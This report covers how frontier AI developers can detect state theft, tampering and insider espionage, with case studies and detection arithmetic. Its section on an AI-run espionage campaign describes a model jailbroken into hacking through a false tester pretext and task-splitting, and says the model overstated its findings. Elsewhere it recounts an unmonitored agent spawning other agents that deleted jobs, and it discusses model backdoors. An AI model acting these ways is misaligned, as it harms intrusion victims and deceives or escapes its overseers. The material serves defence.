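# Detecting Hidden State Operations Against AI Developers and Their Models

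## What is being hidden, from whom, and why detection is hard

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A state's intelligence services may try to copy a model, acquire the know-how to build one, corrupt a model that a rival's government or industry relies on, place an agent among a developer's staff, or use a model for covert propaganda. Such operations usually lose much of their value once the victim learns of them, so the services try to hide them. Detecting them requires finding traces in networks, files, staff conduct and the behaviour of models, and distinguishing those traces from the accidents that happen at any large technology company.

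### What a state might take or corrupt

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, have drawn more attention than any other asset. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on them because they concentrate the computing power, data and research that went into training. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying those costs. The thief still needs suitable hardware and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), though the weights themselves may reveal the architecture.

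Training methods are a separate target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, points out that stolen weights give the thief one working model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. But the method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The other targets are the training data, the training process (the code, machines and settings that turn data into weights) and the behaviour of the finished model, which an attacker would usually rather change than copy.

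An attacker can reach these assets at different points in a model's life. Developers start by collecting data, scraping much of it from public sources and buying more from commercial aggregators, so an outsider can get material into the collection without entering the company's network. As researchers try out new methods, the results end up in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas fit into a few sentences. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

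In the main training run, which comes next, a cluster of specialised chips adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone who can alter the code, the machines or the incoming data can alter the result, and the run saves intermediate copies of the weights that are worth stealing. A further stage, post-training, shapes the model's behaviour with smaller sets of examples and human ratings. Outside firms often supply the raters. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company document of that name, reports that between May 2025 and April 2026 roughly 50,000 people took part in about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models through such vendors, and that only the vendors had vetted them.

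Finally, servers run the finished model for its users, a step known as inference. RAND counts five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, use inside the company, the public interface through which customers' programs send queries, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Somebody could copy the weights from any of these, and a forgotten copy on a less secure machine is as useful to a thief as a well-guarded one. Customers of the public interface have no access to the weights, but a rival can still copy some of the model's ability without a break-in by training another model on its answers (distillation).

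### Theft and tampering

Information security specialists distinguish the confidentiality of data from its integrity. Theft compromises confidentiality by giving data to someone who should not have it, while tampering compromises integrity by making the data or system different from what its owner believes it to be. The *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal (Anthropic, 2026), treats both the unauthorised removal of a model's weights and their malicious modification as critical safety incidents, though the two leave very different evidence.

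Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged and the model keeps working as before, so inspecting the weights afterwards does not reveal the theft. Investigators have to rely on traces of the copying itself, such as log-ins, requests to read the file and outbound data transfers. If no system recorded those events, or the records have expired, investigators have little to work with. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which RAND expected to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Defenders don't have that advantage with a training method that fits in a short message.

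Tampering leaves evidence inside the asset, but that evidence is ambiguous. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The mildest form of subversion is a political slant. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present, is more serious, and the most serious form is a lasting secret loyalty that needs no trigger. In ordinary software, a reviewer can compare the program line by line with the approved version. A reviewer can't check a model this way because its behaviour comes from training, and the effects of poisoned data are mixed into the same numbers as everything else it learned. If a coding model occasionally introduces a security flaw, a foreign intelligence service may have tampered with it, or the flaw may be the kind of error that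 coding models ordinarily make.

Specialists disagree about how easy sabotage would be to detect. Banerjee and Aarne consider it relatively easy, since developers constantly measure their models' performance. Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, argued that covert sabotage with a gradual effect could be very hard to detect and could still waste enough resources to put a developer well behind. Both can be right, because a large drop in performance will show on any benchmark, while a small one is hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary training problems. The fast16 malware is an example of the subtler kind of sabotage, since it altered the results of calculations without stopping them.

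A harmless fault can also look like tampering. In 2026 Anthropic began cryptographically signing the text its models produce internally, so that any later change could be detected. According to the October update of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company's public list of safety goals, the system has so far caught one irregularity, an extremely rare glitch with a benign cause.

### Why counterintelligence is a different job

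Counterintelligence is the work of discovering, understanding and frustrating the operations of a hostile intelligence service. It includes the job of a security team, which finds and closes weaknesses in its own systems and regards an incident as over when the intruder is out. But counterintelligence begins with the opponent, an organisation that has been given a task and will try another route if the first one fails. A service whose phishing emails stop working may send a job applicant or approach a supplier. Closing one route can also make another more attractive. According to the blogger, Anthropic expects that stealing the weights will become the better option as it tightens checks on customers and makes distillation harder.

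The counterintelligence officer therefore wants to know who is acting and why, because the answer suggests where else to look. Using a stolen training method takes plenty of chips and engineers, so a state that lacks them gains more from stealing a finished model. Thiergart's argument about sabotage also depends on motive. A rival that has caught up has less to gain from theft, but it has a great deal to gain from slowing the other side down if AI systems are by then doing much of the research that produces their successors. A defender prepared only for theft would then be monitoring the wrong part of the company.

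An adaptive opponent also distorts the evidence that defenders learn from. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats, well-resourced groups that keep long-term access to their victims, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Published cases are disproportionately those that went wrong for the attacker, so a detector that performs well on them may do worse against a successful operation.

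### How capable the attacker is

Developers and governments now discuss these threats using terms from RAND's study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. The study defined five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), which describe the resources behind a single operation, and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), which describe the defences needed to stop operations at each capacity.

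| Attacker capacity | Approximate resources for one operation | Typical actors | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
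| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The higher security levels are defined by weaker assurances. RAND defines an SL3 system as one that can "likely" stop an OC3 attacker, but an SL5 system only as one that could plausibly be claimed to stop most OC5 operations. OC4 operations are also routine. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 of them a year, and it cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. The insider in the OC3 row is someone acting with few resources. An employee whom a foreign service recruits,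 pays and instructs is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, which SL3's definition does not cover.

The study also listed 38 attack vectors, techniques that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four cover familiar hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, and undermining or bypassing access controls. The others are attacks specific to AI, unusual routes to data such as eavesdropping on electronic emissions, physical entry, the supply chain, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted job candidates. Experts scored how feasible each vector was for each capacity. Eight were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against them. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the list to training methods and counted 44 vectors. Their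 experts were most concerned about human intelligence.

Detection requirements increase with each security level (SL). SL1 requires an access log, and SL2 requires a record of every sensitive interaction and of all copies of the weights. SL3 adds automated anomaly detection, frequent searches for signs of compromise, an insider-threat programme and decoy systems that lure intruders into revealing themselves. SL4 adds hardware protection for the logs, since a state attacker may be able to rewrite them. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart's SL5 Task Force is now trying to prepare for it.

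These levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed far more about the lower levels than the upper ones. Their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would stop everybody to thinking that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale covers only the theft of weights. RAND excluded attacks on integrity, and Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for them, so reaching SL3 doesn't show how well a developer is defended against poisoned data.

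### Where the leading developers stand

The public evidence consists of outsiders' estimates and the developers' own statements. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some were well below that, but stressed that this was a personal estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from mid-2026, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. It adds that some of Anthropic's controls, such as allowing only approved programs to run, already belong to SL4. Anthropic's limits on outgoing bandwidth come close to SL4, but the company enforces them in the network and SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

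Anthropic has published more than most developers, and its statements agree with those estimates. According to the blogger's commentary, the August 2026 report describes protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but places sophisticated insiders and states with novel chains of exploits out of scope. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that higher bar. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison of earlier company plans, reported that Anthropic then intended its next security standard to protect weights against theft by states, and that no other company had stated such a goal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now instead recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for the whole industry once models reach certain dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic will not commit to following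 it on its own.

The nearer goals in its roadmap are to keep central records of all critical development work by January 2027, with AI searching them for signs of insiders and intruders, and to harden its internal systems broadly by July 2027. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon.

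An incident in April 2026 shows how much containment depends on detection. By the blogger's account, contractors at data-labelling vendors used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to several Anthropic models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had been able to access Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks.

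### The arithmetic of rare events

Even a good detector struggles when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that a developer has 5,000 staff and that 2 of them are spies. A detector catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. On average it will flag 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 spies and 0.01 × 4,998 ≈ 50 innocent employees. The chance that a flagged person is a spy is therefore

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 50) ≈ 3.5%.

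The result surprises people because they read "90% accurate" as the chance that a flagged person is a spy, when it is the chance that a spy is flagged. Only 1 in 2,500 staff is a spy (the base rate), so even a 1% false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. A company with no spies would also see about 50 alarms, so the number of alarms is almost no help in judging whether anyone has penetrated it. For half of the people flagged to be spies, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.036%, or one innocent employee in 2,800.

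A second signal is usually easier to find than a detector that good. Suppose investigators give the 52 or so people flagged another test with the same error rates. Suppose also that the two tests are independent, so an innocent person who set off the first is no more likely than any other innocent person to set off the second. About 1.6 spies and 0.5 innocent employees remain, and the chance that a remaining person is a spy rises to about 76%. However, the two tests together catch 81% of spies, down from 90% with the first test alone. The second test can be slow and expensive, because investigators can look closely at 52 people but not at 5,000.

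This depends on the two tests being independent. An engineer rescuing a failed training run at night will set off both an alarm for large downloads and an alarm for work at odd hours. If half of the innocent people flagged by the first test also fail the second, 25 of them remain and the chance falls back to about 6%. A second signal is worth most when it comes from a different source, such as a supplier's records or a warning from a government agency.

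Anthropic already monitors the AI agents its staff use in stages. According to the blogger, automated monitors read a sample of the traffic, a second stage filters out false positives, and about 50 cases a week reach human reviewers. This system cannot flag activity that was never logged. In one case, an employee whose AI use the company did not log set an agent to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started others that also ran unmonitored. The company found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record.

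## Finding an intruder already inside the network

An intruder inside a company's network still has to find the valuable data, gain permission to read it and copy it to an outside machine. Each step leaves records on some machine. State intruders are hard to notice because they take these steps much as an employee or administrator would, so the records look ordinary.

### Valid accounts and trusted tools

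Security software recognises most malware by its code or behaviour. It has no foreign code to detect when an intruder logs in with a stolen password and uses the administration tools already on the victim's machines, a technique called living off the land. The group Volt Typhoon relied on this technique. It is the subject of *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued with the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies. The American agencies attributed the group to the Chinese state and believed it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis.

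The group usually entered through a flaw in a router, firewall or similar device, obtained an administrator's password and connected through the victim's own remote-access service. It copied the database that holds the scrambled passwords of everyone on a Windows network, then did little except explore and return for newer copies. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, in which case an alarm for night-time log-ins would have missed it. The Chinese government has repeatedly criticised accusations that it engages in or supports hacking, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

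CISA (2024) and its partners reported in a separate guide for defenders that Russian state groups use the same methods. Administrators need these tools every day and often ask for exemptions so that security software won't block them. Vulnerability scanners and automated accounts also perform privileged actions at all hours, so a few hostile actions are easy to miss. CISA's red teams, which attack networks to test them, often live off the land too, and defenders rarely detect them.

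Some devices cannot run monitoring software. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had investigated since March 2025. The paper attributes them to a group it calls UNC5221 and to related groups with suspected links to China. The intruders installed BRICKSTORM, a program that gives remote control of a machine, on network appliances, which are closed devices such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. Companies often leave these appliances out of their inventories and central logs.

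From there the intruders used valid passwords to reach vCenter, the software that manages a company's virtual machines (servers that exist as files on a larger computer). In at least two cases they copied whole servers, including the one that stores the company's passwords. Because they never switched the copies on, the security tools installed on them never ran. The vCenter logs recorded the copying. In one published example, the copy existed for less than half an hour. In several other cases the intruders logged in to internal code stores and downloaded entire repositories. At an AI developer, those repositories would contain many of its training methods.

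### How long intruders stay and what the logs lose

Dwell time, the period between an intruder's entry and discovery, varies widely with the type of attacker. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for all the company's 2025 investigations and 122 days for espionage cases. The report describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs, so an organization that follows this standard would have deleted its logs of the initial entry by the time it discovered a typical espionage intrusion.

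| Cases | Dwell time | Part of the stay covered by 90 days of logs |
|---|---|---|
| All Mandiant investigations, 2025 | 14 days (median) | All |
| Espionage cases among them | 122 days (median) | The last 74% |
| BRICKSTORM intrusions | 393 days (average) | The last 23% |
| Some Volt Typhoon victims | At least five years | The last 5% or less |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because a few very long cases can raise an average, such as the BRICKSTORM figure, more than they raise a median. The figures all exclude undiscovered intrusions, so they may understate how long the most careful intruders stay.

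If an intruder enters on 1 January and the victim notices 393 days later, on 29 January of the following year, logs kept for 90 days go back only to 31 October. The records from the first ten months are gone, including those showing how the intruder got in, which passwords it took first and whether it copied anything in the spring. In many of the BRICKSTORM cases, Yoder and colleagues could not determine the entry point because the relevant logs had expired.

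A victim that does not know how the intruder got in cannot be sure it has closed the entry point. It also cannot show that no data left the network, and Mandiant warns that such a company may have to assume the worst case and disclose it. For an AI developer, that would mean treating every model stored on the affected machines as stolen.

Logs may also disappear before the official retention period ends. Many systems overwrite old entries when their storage fills up, according to *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, which Australia's cybersecurity centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies from eight other countries. Because an incident can take up to 18 months to discover, the agencies suggest moving older logs to cheaper, slower storage. Network appliances have little storage, and investigators who examine one often find too little evidence to confirm that an intruder was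 there, according to *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting arm (Kutscher, 2026).

Some evidence outlasts the ordinary logs. Windows servers keep a separate record of who connected to them, which often reaches back much further. In several cases, the intruders had removed BRICKSTORM, but investigators found it in old backups. Logs are also harder to erase if machines send them immediately to a central store that an intruder with administrator rights cannot change. Mandiant recommends an alarm for any machine that unexpectedly stops sending logs, since this may be a sign of the intruder.

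### Threat hunting

An ordinary alarm goes off when activity matches a known pattern. In threat hunting, analysts assume that an intruder is present and look for it. The alternative is often to wait for a warning from outside. In 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim found the first evidence itself. An outside party told the victim in 34%, and the attacker did in 14%. Those attackers were mostly extortionists, whereas spies have no reason to reveal themselves.

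A hunt begins with a list of everything connected to the network. Yoder and colleagues put this step before any search for BRICKSTORM, because analysts cannot examine a device they have forgotten. They suggest starting with the types of appliance that every company has, then asking other teams about specialised equipment, and finally scanning for live network addresses that don't appear in the monitoring software's reports. The scan can find equipment that should have been retired and demonstration units that a salesperson left behind.

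Next, the analysts record what each device and account normally does. An appliance's management address, for example, should contact the public internet only to fetch updates and send crash reports to its manufacturer. Administrators know most of this, but CISA's teams often find that security staff work separately from them and so never learn it. If an intruder has been inside for a year, a record based on the past 90 days will also include the intruder's activity as normal behaviour.

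The analysts then need a hypothesis specific enough that they could disprove it from the logs, such as "someone is using one of our firewalls to log in to Windows servers". Lists of known hostile addresses are a poor starting point against this type of opponent. Yoder and colleagues found no case of the intruders using the same control address or the same copy of the malware against two victims. The intruders' methods changed less, so a hypothesis about methods stays useful for longer. Scanning for characteristic fragments of code also worked well against BRICKSTORM, which several Mandiant customers discovered by scanning their backups.

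To test the firewall hypothesis, an analyst searches the Windows log-in records for the appliance addresses in the inventory. If there are many results, the analyst can sort them by frequency to find the rare ones. Some log-ins will be legitimate. For example, a remote-access gateway may use a known service account to look up users in the company directory, and a vulnerability scanner logs in to machines to check them. The analyst can check whether the account, destination and timing fit such an explanation. If a log shows that somebody copied a server, the analyst can ask the administrators whether they intended it.

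Defenders who confirm one infection should widen the search. The BRICKSTORM intruders typically worked through one infected appliance and kept two or more others in reserve, so cleaning the first would not have removed them. In one case they installed a new copy of the malware after the victim's investigation had begun and set it to stay silent until a date months ahead. A victim therefore has to repeat the search later, whether it evicts the intruder at once or watches it first.

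A hunt that finds nothing is reassuring only if the logs would have recorded an intruder's activity. In the firewall example, an empty result means little if half the servers were not sending their login records.

### Hunting in a training cluster

In a training cluster, the usual alarms for large transfers or activity at odd hours would mostly flag people doing their jobs. Researchers routinely copy saved weights to other machines for testing, and they rescue failed runs at night.

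Public cases give hunters little to work from. As of February 2026, Google had not observed any advanced state-backed group directly attacking frontier models or generative AI products, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026). Hunters can still adapt the methods used in corporate networks. Their inventory has to cover more than the machines with AI chips, because an intruder could also settle in the storage servers, the network switches, the small management computers built into many servers, the systems that build and deploy code, or the vault that holds passwords.

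The baseline should link each transfer to a reason. The scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, records who started each job. If the storage system records who read which file, an analyst can match file reads to jobs. The analyst can then test a plausible hypothesis, such as that someone with a researcher's password is reading saved weights outside any scheduled job.

Suppose the cluster records 20,000 such reads in a month and 98% of them match a job. That leaves 400. If 380 of these come from people using machines they have used for the same model before, the analyst has 20 to examine by hand. The second filter would also discard reads by an intruder who controls the researcher's own workstation. Checking a random sample of the 380 would partly make up for this.

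Most of the 20 will have an ordinary explanation, such as a debugging session or a move to new storage. The simplest test is to ask the researcher, preferably in person or by phone, because an email could warn the intruders. In some of the BRICKSTORM cases, intruders read the mailboxes of developers and system administrators. If the researcher did not make the transfer, the analyst looks for everything else that came from the same machine and account, and for other accounts used from that machine. Limits on traffic leaving the cluster provide a separate check, because they apply no matter whose password the intruder is using.

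### Honeytokens

A honeytoken is a fake credential, file or record that nobody has reason to touch, so any use of it raises an alarm. It works best where intruders search. In the BRICKSTORM cases, intruders apparently emptied a password vault with an automated tool, and they used a password they had read earlier in an administrator's script. A developer could put a false entry in its vault, a false cloud key in a script and an unused administrator account in the company directory. In a training cluster, it could add a file that looks like the saved weights of an unreleased model.

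Decoys cause few false alarms because honest work almost never involves them. Those few can come from backup software that reads every file, scanners that probe accounts, or a curious researcher who opens something with an interesting name. Fake credentials cause fewer false alarms than fake files because backup software copies a script containing a password but does not log in with it.

Even a honeytoken that misses many intruders can be useful if it raises few false alarms. In the earlier example of a developer with 5,000 staff and 2 spies, only about 3.5% of the people flagged were spies. Suppose honeytokens catch only half of the spies, and one innocent employee in 5,000 touches a honeytoken by accident. On average there will be one true alarm and one false alarm, which is few enough for investigators to pursue both.

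Honeytokens cannot reveal an intruder who never comes across them. Someone who already has the right account and knows where the weights are does not need to search, and an insider may know which entries are false. An intruder who copies a whole server and reads it elsewhere does not trigger the alarms on the files inside, though trying a fake password from the copy still triggers one. A year without a honeytoken alarm is therefore weak evidence that the network is clean.

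### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), the group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said he was not familiar with the report, objected to accusations made without evidence and said China opposed hacking.

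The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. Claude also exaggerated its findings and reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

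Outside experts questioned how much of this anyone could verify. The report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical details (such as addresses and file fingerprints) that let other organisations search their own networks. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that security researcher Kevin Beaumont said this left defenders with nothing to act on. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with partners. The Stack collected similar complaints from other practitioners. It also quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of frightening people so that open-source models would be regulated out of existence. His accusation is about Anthropic's motives and is not evidence for or against the intrusions having taken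 place.

Experts also dispute how automated the campaign was. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to accept and thought the campaign was closer to advanced automation than to real autonomy, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but thought it was new that an AI had largely coordinated them. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the software around Claude and that this was the hardest part. Anthropic's percentage appears to cover running the campaign but not building that software. Klein estimated that without AI the campaign would have needed a team of about ten.

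The attribution has also drawn doubts. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could build its own, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups but said he could not disclose all of the evidence, so outsiders have had to take the attribution largely on trust.

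The pace matters more to a defender than the exact percentage, and later cases support what the account says about pace. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. This evidence also comes from Anthropic and covers only attackers who used Claude.

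### When the alarm waits for a person

One of the criminal groups in that report went from a stolen developer token (a credential that lets a program log in) to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If an analyst takes four hours to look at an alert about the token, the intruder will already be an administrator who can interfere with the logs. Criminals have also become faster by cooperating more closely. Mandiant found that the median time between one group breaking in and a second group getting access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

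An espionage group can take control of a network in an afternoon and then stay quiet for a year, so defenders have only a short time when the intruder is easy to notice. Some first responses therefore have to be automatic. But an automatic response to an alarm that is often false would keep interrupting legitimate work, and stopping a training run by mistake is expensive. A honeytoken is a better trigger because its alarms are rarely false. When one is, a mild first step, such as suspending one account until its owner confirms their identity, limits the damage.

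Defenders can also look for activity that is too fast for a person. A researcher's account that performs several operations per second is either running a program or controlled by someone else. In the 2025 campaign, Claude systematically tried to log in to many internal systems with the passwords it had collected. An agent that does this is likely to produce a burst of failed log-ins and to try any honeytoken among the passwords.

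Attackers can also use AI to evade detection. Anthropic describes a group it links to Russian espionage that used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. A detector that looks for a particular file may therefore stop working soon after the detector is released. Records of behaviour, such as an appliance logging in to a server it has never contacted before, do not depend on the file.

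The 2026 evidence on AI as a detector is weaker. In 2024, CISA and its partners recommended machine-learning systems that compare all logs with normal behaviour, and Mandiant's 2026 report calls AI a force multiplier for security teams. Both endorse AI without establishing how many intruders such systems catch or how many innocent people they flag. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign, but by then its investigators already knew which activity to examine.

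Companies that provide AI models have more concrete results from monitoring how attackers use those models. Anthropic investigated the Russia-linked group's use of Claude and identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted or planned to target. Google saw an unidentified group use Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials, and later observed phishing attempts against those accounts. A provider can thus sometimes warn a victim before the victim's own systems detect the attack, but not if the attacker runs its own model.

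A developer can use a red-team exercise to test whether an AI monitor would find a quiet intruder. Mandiant advises companies to have red teams imitate current attackers, including their use of legitimate tools, and to time how long the defenders take to notice. The developer could run this exercise with and without the monitor to see how much sooner the monitor finds the red team, and review its other alerts from the same weeks to see how many innocent employees it flags.

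## Detecting spies among staff, applicants and visitors

An insider is someone who misuses legitimate access. Unlike the BRICKSTORM intruders, who had to steal passwords before they could read anything, an insider already has a password, a badge and a reason to be in the building. Investigators therefore rely less on technical alarms and more on comparing records, such as where a person's badge and laptop were at the same moment.

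### How a service gains an insider

An intelligence service can train its own candidate for a job at a developer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this as costly but highly effective, and note that the agent's training may have begun long before the service chose its target. Such a candidate can have a real name, degree and good employment record, in which case an ordinary background check finds nothing wrong.

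An applicant using an invented or borrowed identity is easier to catch, because the documents, references and address all have to support it. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 securities filing that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). A false identity does not prove that a state is involved, since ordinary fraudsters also want well-paid jobs, but some of these schemes do have links to states. In 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for keeping employers' laptops at her home so that workers linked to North Korea would appear to be in the United States. An employer can check whether several new employees have asked for their laptops to be sent to the same address.

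An intelligence service can avoid the hiring process by recruiting someone who already works at the company. It may offer money, appeal to a grievance or a political conviction, or arrange a romantic relationship. It may also get information without the employee noticing. In elicitation, for example, a friendly stranger at a conference steers a technical conversation towards the details the service needs. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

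Twitter, now X, is a documented case of recruitment at a technology company. Prosecutors charged two former employees and a Saudi citizen with passing information about users to Saudi officials, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. A jury convicted one of the employees, Ahmad Abouammo, in August 2022. The recruitment left financial traces. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* records a charge that he gave the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official.

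Coercion often starts when an intelligence service persuades someone to do a seemingly minor favour, then reveals that it was a crime and threatens to report it. The service can also threaten relatives, especially if they live where it can reach them. In its filing, Anthropic warns that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees, but does not say that this has happened. An employee under such pressure may work exactly as before, so the company will often learn of it only if the employee comes forward. Employees must therefore not lose their jobs for reporting a threat.

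The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an American industry association, believes that better technical defences have pushed foreign services towards recruiting and planting people. Its *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025) gives no figures for this shift, but argues plausibly that small companies and universities are less aware of the danger than defence contractors, whose staff the government vets.

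### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen living in California, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its data centres. In March 2024 prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The files he allegedly stole described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer. They contained the know-how for building such a system but no model weights.

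According to the indictment, Ding began uploading files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and copied more than 500 over the next year. In June 2022, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer. He spent the following winter in China, where he met investors, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company there.

Google first noticed Ding's uploads on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded files to a second personal account while in China. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. He resigned later that month. On 29 December Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company. It then suspended his access, searched his earlier network activity and found the first year of uploads, which had begun about 19 months before.

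Google had logs of Ding's uploads all along, and they still existed when its investigators finally looked. If it had kept logs for only 90 days, the last of them would have disappeared by August 2023. The badge records contained a second sign. Security footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at an American office in December, while Ding was in China. Automatically comparing badge scans with log-in locations could have caught the contradiction the same day.

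The investigators lost another three weeks by accepting the signed statement. They should have searched the older records on 2 December, because an employee caught uploading files once may have done it before. Instead, they waited until they received news from outside the company.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that the documents were not trade secrets, because thousands of Google employees could open them. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body connected with one, but not that a government had directed him. The verdict therefore does not establish whether one did.

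### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The charge is unproved. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, adds details and OpenAI's statement.

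| Date in 2026 | What prosecutors or OpenAI say happened |
|---|---|
| September | Cameras record Alfozan near an executive conference room about six times, though he has no authority to use it |
| 24 to 30 September | He asks a chatbot about building and encrypting an audio recorder, through his wife's account |
| About 28 September | Someone plugs a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, into the back of the room's television |
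| 30 September | An OpenAI security team finds it |
| 5 October | A newly installed camera films Alfozan looking behind the television; at about this time he leaves a bag holding a second recorder in another room |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests him and OpenAI dismisses him |

OpenAI's technical surveillance countermeasures team, which searches rooms for listening devices, found the recorder during a sweep after it had been in place for about two days, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). The room had no camera at the time. OpenAI said it used its own models to understand the device and identify the employee, but it gave no details showing how much the models contributed.

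Some of the alleged preparation left traces in OpenAI's records. Alfozan had used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where the leadership met. Many employees look up meeting rooms for ordinary reasons, and some walk past the executives' rooms every day. Doing both is more unusual, but investigators knew which room mattered only after they found the recorder.

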